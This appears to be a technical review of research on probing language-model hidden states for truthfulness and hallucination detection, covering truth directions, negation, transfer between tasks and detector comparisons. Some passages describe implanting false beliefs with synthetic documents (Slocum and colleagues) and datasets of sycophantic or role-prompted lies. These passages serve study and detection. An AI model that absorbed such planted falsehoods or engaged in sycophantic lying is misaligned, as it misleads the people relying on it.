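A probe that reads the hidden state at an answer can use information from the question or from the answer itself. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate these sources in 12 models on four sets of questions. They blocked attention from the answer to the key question tokens in every layer up to the one they probed. For the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?" and the answer "Columbia", these tokens were "South Carolina" and "capital". If blocking them reversed the probe's prediction of whether the answer was a hallucination, they called the case question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored.

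The probe's output changed greatly in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. Blocking random question tokens had a negligible effect. In a second test, the researchers replaced the subject of correctly answered questions with one from another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's predictions flipped much more often in question-anchored cases. Finally, they ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases but stayed nearly the same in answer-anchored ones.

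Question-anchored cases involved better-known subjects and had more accurate answers. Luo and colleagues conclude that models use the question when they have the relevant knowledge and rely on patterns in their own answers when they don't. The way the researchers defined the groups could explain part of this more simply. If removing the question pushes most verdicts towards "hallucination", the verdict will flip for correct answers but not for answers the probe already classified as hallucinations, which would make the question-anchored group more accurate. The test with replaced subjects avoids this problem by using only correct answers, so it is the best evidence that the two groups really differ.

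The pathways describe how a probe gets its information, which isn't necessarily how the model arrives at its answer. A second probe can predict the pathway from the hidden states, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 on three of the models. This shows that the pathway is decodable, but not that the model uses that information, so it isn't enough to support Luo and colleagues' description of the result as self-awareness.

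### Known and unknown before the first word

Some of these signals exist before the model answers. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, drew 791,060 mostly obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked about each in Arabic and English. They sampled eight answers from a model for each question. A fact was classed as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if 25% to 75% were, and unknown otherwise. This rule handles lucky guesses better than the test of Kim and colleagues, because a fact with only one right answer in eight still counts as unknown.

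They then trained linear probes on the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes had to separate known facts from unknown ones for which all eight answers were wrong:

| Model | AUROC | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.923 | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.890 | 65% |

Question length gave at most 0.58 and the popularity of the question's subject at most 0.60, so neither explains the result. The probe's scores are lower in the larger models, which Aijaz and colleagues interpret as knowledge becoming harder for a linear probe to read. But they labelled the facts separately for each model, and a larger model may know more facts that resemble its unknown ones, which would make the task harder. Three models from two families are also too few to establish a trend.

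The more serious gap is the lack of a classifier that uses only the question's words. Probing the layer-0 state gave about 0.5, but that state contains only the embedding of the prompt's last token, which is normally the same formatting token for every question, so the result doesn't show how much the question's words could predict. They might predict a lot, because different models largely lack the same facts. Across model families, the overlap between two models' unknown facts (the facts unknown to both, divided by those unknown to either) was 0.75 to 0.91, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. The probe may therefore partly detect questions that are hard for any model.

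These results are also compatible with the failure on associated errors. The probes separate facts that a model reliably gets right from facts it never gets right, leaving out those it gets right only sometimes. Most of the facts are obscure, and most errors on obscure facts are unassociated. A probe that scores well on this task might therefore still miss a confident mistake about Obama.

### Refusal is easier to read than correctness

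Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, supplied the missing control by comparing each probe with the best of several predictors that used only the question's words, its topic or its expected difficulty. The probes took as input the hidden state just before the first word of the answer. The study's 784 questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended.

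When Qwen3-1.7B failed a question, the probe predicted whether it would refuse or answer wrongly 7.4 percentage points better than the strongest of these predictors. The gain was 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which refused nearly all the later questions it could not answer. For predicting correctness, Qwen's hidden states added 2.4 points over all questions and 3.0 on facts from before the cutoff, but did 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. Much of the apparent correctness signal in hidden states can therefore reflect the difficulty of the question.

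Refusals form a compact group in Qwen's last layer because nearly all of them begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe mainly detects the word the model is about to write. When Kazei translated the probe's direction into tokens, the top ten were all versions of "as".

The model also has more than one refusal direction. Kazei found one with the probe, another with a sparse autoencoder, and a third by directly maximising the probability of a refusal opening. They were 50° to 81° apart, yet steering along any of them made most of the model's wrong answers open like refusals, though only about a third of these became actual refusals. Steering in the opposite direction mostly turned refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, so the directions control how an answer opens and not whether the model has the fact.

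None of the autoencoder's 32,768 features was a comparable marker for wrong answers, and the strongest candidates reflected topic and phrasing. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the states, so a marker could exist in the rest. But the result fits a model that tries to answer by default and has no separate state for making up an answer.

### Does a model need to represent correctness?

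Kazei explains the contrast by arguing that a model's late hidden states must encode refusal, because refusing is something the model does, but that the model need not represent correctness, which is a relation between its answer and the world.

Two imaginary worlds could contain exactly the same texts even if Rod Steiger won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor in one and every record of the ceremony was mistaken in the other. Two models trained identically in these worlds would have identical hidden states, so any probe would produce the same output for "Rod Steiger", though the answer is right in only one world. A hidden state can thus be related to truth only through the text that shaped it.

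The same is true of an encyclopedia, which can still be a good guide to the facts. But the argument does predict that when the training text and the world disagree, a truth probe's output will match the text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this experiment in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on ordinary web text and 40,000 made-up documents that presented a falsehood as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then applied a probe trained on general knowledge to the hidden states 44% of the way through the model's layers. For most of the falsehoods, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

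The most absurd claims were an exception. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to detect implanted falsehoods in Llama 3.1 8B, testing each on a subject it had not seen. These probes caught most implausible claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. A probe can apparently detect a falsehood that clashes with much else the model has learned, but not one that fits in well. The successes don't prove that the model disbelieves the claims, because the made-up documents differed from ordinary text in other ways, including more expressions of surprise.

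Kazei's other results show that probes for correctness can succeed, which is consistent with the argument. On two question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B added 24.9 and 21.3 points over the text-based predictors, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left out refusals. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. One possible cause is that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently but wrongly. Such training rewards a model for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it could add information about correctness to the hidden states. Kazei could not test this because the models differ in many other ways.

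Hidden states can also carry information about an error when the error is a slip, because the model has stored a fact that contradicts its answer. If LLaMA sometimes answers "Honolulu", its states may contain evidence against "Chicago", whereas a model that has only learned "Chicago" has no such conflict. Cheang and colleagues did not separate associated errors by whether the model could give the right answer with another prompt. Doing so would show whether the remaining AUROC of 0.69 comes mostly from slips.

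## One truth direction or many

A truth direction is a direction in hidden-state space that separates true from false statements in a dataset. The strong claim is that a model has a single truth direction that works for every subject. A probe trained on statements about cities should then also work on arithmetic and on the model's own answers, and directions found on different tasks should be nearly parallel. The weak claim is that each task has its own direction. A probe trained on one task should then score an AUROC of about 0.5 on the others, and the directions should be about perpendicular, as unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always are.

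### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without being told which statements are true. It starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Exactly one of them is true. To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, the method subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two states into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

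L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalises the probe for answering 0.5 every time. For the question about cats, four possible outputs give these losses:

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
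| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The answer in the last row is wrong, but its loss is the same as the first row's, so the method finds an axis but doesn't determine which end is "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one label, averaged 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% when transferred to other datasets, about as good as training on each dataset separately. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may represent truth in a way that does not depend on the task.

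However, many other properties also reverse between the two texts. Suppose a probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for questions about animals, and the opposite for all other questions. This probe has zero loss, though it does not track truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that CCS does not optimise for knowledge, and reports controlled experiments in which CCS finds other features instead.

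### Why "not" defeats a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark returned to labeled data, using very simple statements. They found that the direction separating true statements from false ones depends on the size of the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in LLaMA-2-70B both kinds separate along a common direction.

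Some of their probes transfer well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a predictor that uses only the wording and is trained and tested on the same data as the probe. After training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, the wording predictor scored 0.49 on Spanish-to-English translations, while the probes of the 13B and 70B models both scored 0.97, so shared wording cannot explain their transfer. But after training on "larger than" and testing on "smaller than", the wording predictor scored 0.00, the 13B probe 0.07 and the 70B probe 0.55. A score near 0 means that nearly every prediction is reversed, which would happen if the predictor had learned that a big first number makes a statement true.

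Negation causes a similar reversal, and Herrmann and Levinstein had already shown that it defeats probes trained on statements without "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average state for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. With μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), the states are:

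| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

Taking the difference of means in the affirmative row gives a probe direction of (2, 4). The true negated statement scores −6 along this direction and the false one scores 6, so the probe misclassifies both. If t_P were (0, 1), negated statements would all score 0, and if it were (0, 0.5), the probe would classify them correctly. The first number separates true from false in all three cases, so a probe can fail completely on negated statements even when the model has a general truth direction.

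Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic. The general direction classified affirmative and negated statements well, while the polarity-sensitive one misclassified nearly all negated statements. They found the same structure in models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, but at a single layer of each.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At 22% depth, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At 38% depth, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used for a closely related model, each explained about 33%. In deeper layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities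 likewise had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones between 13% and 31% depth, but did well from the middle layers on. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes for affirmative and negated statements were first opposite, then perpendicular, then aligned. The formula predicts this sequence if t_P starts out longer than t_G and then shrinks. The two-dimensional picture is therefore best understood as describing one stage in the hidden state's passage through the layers.

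### The signal in the model's own answers

All the statements so far came from researchers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) instead let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely, then trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. They counted every error as a hallucination.

Orgad and colleagues' first result is about which token to probe. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. They call such tokens the exact answer tokens, and used a language model to find them. The table compares probes at three token positions with the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, which was the best of their detectors that use only the model's output. The Winobias questions are about whom a pronoun refers to.

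| Detector (AUROC) | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

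The truth signal is strong right after the question, fades as the model starts writing, and peaks at the exact answer. Probing only the last token can therefore miss much of what the states contain. Probes usually work best on the middle to later layers.

The probes can also predict what kind of error a model tends to make. For each TriviaQA question, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes on the state at the model's most probable answer recognised questions with more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) and those the model mostly got right (0.81 to 0.88). They did much worse when the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67), or when a right and a wrong answer were about equally common (0.61 to 0.68). So the states are a better guide to how scattered a model's answers are than to whether a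 stable answer is wrong. This pattern would arise if confident errors drew on the same recall as correct answers.

When Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some of the groups where the model had no preference for the right answer, but hardly at all where the model was already mostly right. They had trained the probe on labelled answers to the same task, though, so this result isn't evidence for or against a general truth direction.

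Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, though the scoring was generous because they counted 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for reversed signals. The apparent support for a single truth direction mostly disappeared when they subtracted the score of the lowest-logit detector, which needs no training. The probes still transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about films) or common-sense reasoning (Winobias, Winogrande and a test of entailment). Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in several skill-specific ways. They could not explain some results, such as why transfer from TriviaQA to maths works better than the reverse.

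### Two opposite results from 2025

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for separate directions. The paper covers three models and seven sets of questions, from general knowledge to biology and school maths. Its main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, at the token that ends the answer. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exception was the pair for two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59.

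They then trained sparse probes, which use as few of the state's 3,584 numbers as possible. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of these numbers. Training on more tasks did not help much either. Probes trained on six tasks did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and so did the best weighted sum of the six separate directions. A more complex detector with 16 small networks did no better.

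Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on simple affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The number of topics on which the probes transferred grew with the ability of the model:

| Model | Topics with transfer to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
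| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues infer that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. They set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. They chose one layer per model, at roughly 33% to 42% depth, which in Llama-3.1-8B is about where the polarity-sensitive direction is becoming less dominant. Some of the weaker models might have passed at a deeper layer.

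The rest of their evidence is stronger. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and on TriviaQA. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Probes scored 1.0 on statements about animals when the model was trained, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when its weights were random, so the probes did not create the signal.

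They also used a probe to filter answers that the model had sampled for TriviaQA. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, which raised the share that were right from 55.29% to 64.06%. The filter therefore removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. The experiment did not compare the probe with a filter based on the probability of each answer, the baseline that mattered so much to Orgad and colleagues.

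The two papers use probes to detect different things. Bao and colleagues mostly use statements or answers that someone else supplied, and the probe classifies the text as true or false. Azizian and colleagues, like Orgad and colleagues, use probes to predict whether the model's own answer is right. If a model has learned a misconception, its state for the wrong answer may well lie on the "true" side of a truth direction, next to its right answers. To separate them, a probe must rely on something else, such as confidence or difficulty, which is more likely to vary by task. Both results could therefore be correct.

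Difficulty also matters for supplied statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on whether exactly two of two listed cities are in France, and it scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain the information. On statements with three arithmetic operations, even a probe trained on the same task could score close to chance. Poor transfer to such a task may only mean that the model has not worked out the answer.

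### Why the angle can mislead

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both claims are partly right. They think a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions.

The experiments mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at 41% depth. The data covered five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the other four, but nearly all of them failed on two further datasets, scoring about 0.55. One dataset contains sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer for one that the user prefers. In the other, a prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements count as lies because the model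 is expected to say false things.

To explain the pattern, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions in two ways. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer scores. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, accounted for 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The weighting matters because hidden states hardly vary in most directions. For example, the probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the first number of the state has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two numbers are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or 0.83, and the probes give similar outputs on these data.

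This is a good reason to distrust the small cosines that Azizian and colleagues reported, but not their transfer scores. Poulis and colleagues gave another reason when they put a question about correctness before the same simple statements. The new truth directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones over much of the network, but transfer between the two formats dropped sharply only at certain layers.

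The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely match its scores must also do well. The measure describes transfer geometrically but doesn't explain why some domains share a direction and others don't.

### Removing truth one direction at a time

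A probe trained on all domains together did well on all of them, including the two difficult ones. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general directions exist. But a joint probe can also succeed by adding up separate directions. Suppose true and false statements have the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one task, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. The two truth directions are perpendicular, so neither works on the other task, yet the direction (1, 1) classifies both perfectly. Azizian and colleagues found a very similar pattern in their seven tasks, where a single probe trained on all of them did nearly as well as seven separate probes, and so did the sum of the separate directions.

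Ying and colleagues therefore tried to take the mixture apart, using a procedure they call stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection):

1. Train a probe on all domains together and keep its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every hidden state, so that no probe can use it again.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. This gives a series of perpendicular general directions.
4. Do the same for groups of related domains, to remove what only those domains share.
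5. Train probes on one domain at a time with the remaining states.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on a test in which a model hides insider trading, and the next four also did well. The main text reports removing 14 shared directions, while an appendix reports more. After the removal, probes still classified the domain they were trained on with high accuracy, but most were near chance on every other domain.

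A second "truth direction" can be a remnant of the first, because a probe's direction seldom captures the whole difference between two classes. The number of directions is therefore not a count of separate truth codes. For example, in the table of eight invented states near the start of this report, the direction (1, 3) separates true from false perfectly. Removing it leaves only the perpendicular direction (3, −1), which still has an AUROC of 13/16, or 0.81.

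A different experiment by Ying and colleagues avoids this problem. They used LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a label while changing the states as little as possible. After they erased one type of truth and retrained the probes, probes for that type fell to chance, but probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data. Some of these other probes now transferred to certain domains and failed on others. A single direction shared by all types could not produce these results.

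The signal that remains after erasure may not represent truth, however. A language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features. If false statements about fiction tend to contain different words from true ones, a probe for fiction could rely on that difference and would fail in other domains. Training a predictor on wording alone in each domain would show how much of the domain-specific signal comes from such differences.

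Steering experiments give little support for a general truth direction. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at 47% depth and compared the log probabilities of a right answer and a wrong answer of the same kind for each of 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the log probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average (multiplying its odds by about 1.05), while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (multiplying its odds by about 0.93). Steering rarely switched the model's preference from the wrong answer to the right one. The general direction may have done worse because its training data included sycophantic lies, which have little to do with recalling facts. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction could be just a sum of specific directions, and that the model uses only those.

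### How far the spectrum reconciles the two claims

Models do not use a single direction for every type of truth, since probes for one type still work after another type is erased. They do not use a separate direction for each type either, because probes transfer almost perfectly between definitions and facts about the world, and from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary. A spectrum between these two views fits the results, but it would also fit nearly any other table of transfer scores, and it does not predict which tasks will share a direction.

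It also stretches the meaning of "truth". In the dataset with the dishonest role, a probe that followed literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, because the labels are reversed. A direction that does well on both this dataset and ordinary facts must therefore track something that depends on the prompt. Chat training may also matter. Probes trained on the basic types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 in the chat version.

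The best test of a shared direction is to try the probe on a task it was not trained on, using questions the model can answer. The layer should be chosen without using that task, and the scores obtained from wording and output logits should be subtracted. No experiment described here meets all of these conditions. Ying and colleagues cite 2024 work by Junteng Liu and others in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Azizian and colleagues had only six training tasks, which may have been too little variety for their probes to find what the tasks share. But with 40 datasets, a new task is also more likely to resemble one the probe was trained on.

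## Detecting hallucinations from hidden states, and which results survive controls

A hallucination detector scores each answer and flags those above a threshold. It has to work on the answers a model gives in practice, but it doesn't need a truth direction that works on every task. Researchers have reported AUROCs from about 0.5 to 1.00 for such detectors, sometimes for much the same probe on the same benchmark. Many of these differences seem to depend more on who wrote the answers and where the labels came from than on the detectors.

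### Three kinds of detector

The simplest kind is a supervised probe. Azaria and Mitchell introduced the best-known one, SAPLMA, in 2023. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, uses a typical version of the recipe:

1. Run the model on a question followed by an answer.
2. Record the hidden state at the answer's last token after every layer.
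3. For each layer, train a classifier on labelled examples to predict whether the answer is true.
4. Keep the layer whose classifier does best.

Other papers use the name SAPLMA for either logistic regression at one layer or a small neural network, so two SAPLMA scores may come from different probes.

INSIDE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no labels. It relies on the idea that a model's answers vary more when the model lacks the fact. The method samples K answers to the same question, records the hidden state at the end of each, and measures how far these states spread. If X holds the K states as rows, with their average subtracted, the score is

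EigenScore = log det(XXᵀ/D + αI)

Here D is the number of entries in a state, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant (0.001 in Aiersilan's version) that keeps the determinant above zero. Suppose there are two answers, each with a two-entry state. If the states are identical, X is zero, the determinant is 0.001², and the score is −13.8. If the states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the determinant is about 0.001 and the score rises to −6.9. A higher score counts as a sign of hallucination.

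Semantic entropy also samples several answers, but it compares their meanings. A language model sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Suppose that a model names Greenland's national animal ten times, and that six answers mean "polar bear", three "Arctic fox" and one "musk ox". The entropy of the groups is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 = 1.295 bits

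The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 if they all differed. It would still be 1.295 if the six matching answers were "Arctic fox", because the formula measures disagreement, not error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time, as it may with an associated error, has an entropy of 0.

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as long as generating one. Semantic entropy probes avoid this repeated sampling for new questions. Researchers compute the entropy for a set of training questions, then train a probe to predict it from the hidden states of a single run. Training doesn't require labels for which answers are true, but the probe, like semantic entropy itself, misses errors that the model repeats consistently across samples.

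### Supplied answers and a model's own answers

Aiersilan tested SAPLMA-style probes and INSIDE on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the four datasets had 400 items, half true and half false, and the benchmark supplied the answers. Linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.00, while INSIDE reached 0.433 to 0.529. The probe figures are slightly inflated because they come from the layer that scored best on about 80 test answers.

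The comparison is not a fair test of INSIDE, because the method ignores the supplied answer and samples new ones from the question. When a true and a false answer follow the same question, both get the same score apart from sampling noise, so the AUROC has to be about 0.5. Aiersilan recognises this and attributes the result to the test, not the method.

Sampling does much better when the labels are for the model's own answers. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, had three models answer questions from four datasets and used GPT-4o to judge each answer against a reference. Semantic entropy, a sampling method, reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.81. Their detector, DRIFT, is a small network trained on the states of one intermediate layer. It scored 0.76 to 0.94 using the answer's tokens and 0.71 to 0.87 using only the question's tokens, which are available before the model starts to answer.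 They picked the best layer for every combination of model, dataset and method, so these scores are all somewhat inflated.

The transfer tests all used the layer at 68% depth in Qwen-2.5-7B. Detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another mostly scored 0.75 to 0.93 with answer tokens. All four datasets consist of questions with short factual or multiple-choice answers, so the tests measure transfer between fairly similar tasks.

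### What removing one direction proves

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked how complicated a detector has to be. They used three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets with supplied answers: TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people into common misconceptions, and two collections of dialogues, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. They computed the difference of means, δ, between the states of hallucinated and factual answers. Then they compared probes that had access to different parts of the state. The table gives averages over all nine combinations of model and dataset:

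| What the probe can use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the projection onto δ | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions | 0.928 |
| All directions, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| All directions except δ | 0.499 |

Removing δ almost guarantees a score near chance, whatever the data look like, because it gives the two classes the same average state. At zero weights, the slope of logistic regression's loss is proportional to the difference between the class averages, so the slope is now zero. The loss is convex, so no other weights can do better. The last row is therefore weak evidence that a single mean shift dominates the signal, though Lee and colleagues present it as direct evidence.

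The eight invented states from the introduction to probes show how misleading this can be. The direction (1, 3) separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly, while the difference of means is (2, 1). Removing the difference of means leaves only the direction (1, −2), along which both classes average −1 and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Detection falls to chance even though the removed direction was not the one that best separated the classes.

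In the first row of the table, δ alone gives a good detector (0.834) but not the best one (0.952). Lee and colleagues attribute most of this gap to correlated noise. A classifier can correct for such noise by using the covariance of the state's entries, but that covariance is hard to estimate in about 4,000 dimensions. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which is designed for that problem, reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap.

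They also built twelve more elaborate detectors, each testing one idea, such as tracking how the state's length changes across layers. None beat penalised logistic regression. Eleven have scores for training and testing on the same dataset, ranging from 0.680 to 0.890. The twelfth only transfers a probe between datasets. Most are simplified designs, not published systems, so the scores don't rank published detectors. A small neural network given the whole state came within 0.002 of logistic regression in every case, so a nonlinear probe has little to gain when the answers are supplied.

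### Choosing the layer

The best layer for detection depends on the model. Lee and colleagues found it at 38% to 44% depth in Llama-3.1-8B, 44% to 50% in Mistral-7B, and 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. Aiersilan's linear probes on natural text peaked at similar depths. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that detection in Llama-3.3-70B kept improving well past the middle. On one dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.741 at 20% depth to 0.862 at 60% and 0.898 at 85%, the deepest single layer they tested.

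Probing a poorly chosen layer lowers the score by a few points. Lee and colleagues found that a probe on the last layer averaged 0.918, one on the middle layer 0.941, and one on the best layer 0.952. Their method, LayerMix, scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, trains probes on the top five, and averages their predictions, which reached 0.954. This is only 0.002 above the best single layer, but LayerMix can be used without knowing which layer that is.

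Choosing a layer by cross-validation requires labels. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, 2026) instead proposes choosing the layer at the first effective peak in intrinsic dimension, which researchers can estimate without labels. Wang reports that this layer is consistently the best or close to it for both question answering and summarisation. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that probes for sentence-level properties approach their best accuracy around such a peak.

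A rule for selecting layers should beat a random choice. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, chose layers where the average states of factual and hallucinated tokens differed most in direction. They later tested four classifiers on one random set of layers, and all four detected the start of hallucinations better than with the chosen layers.

### Twenty-two detectors and a text baseline

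Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the broadest comparison, with 22 detection methods, twelve models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and six datasets. They applied all the methods to Llama-3.3-70B and a few to the other eleven models. They write that in four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the model responds freely and its responses are labeled afterwards.

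Their main control uses no language model. It scores how similar the wording of an answer is to the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. If a detector doesn't beat this score by at least 0.05, they treat its success as an artefact of the benchmark. The table shows selected results on Llama-3.3-70B. The difference-of-means method scores each state by its cosine similarity to the average difference between correct and hallucinated answers. The layer-difference probe, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method, is a logistic regression on how the state changes between four layers at 60% to 85% depth. They call it DRIFT, but it is unrelated to Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector of the same name.

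| Method (AUROC) | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.44 | – | – |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Layer-difference probe | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
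| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance across ten samples | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
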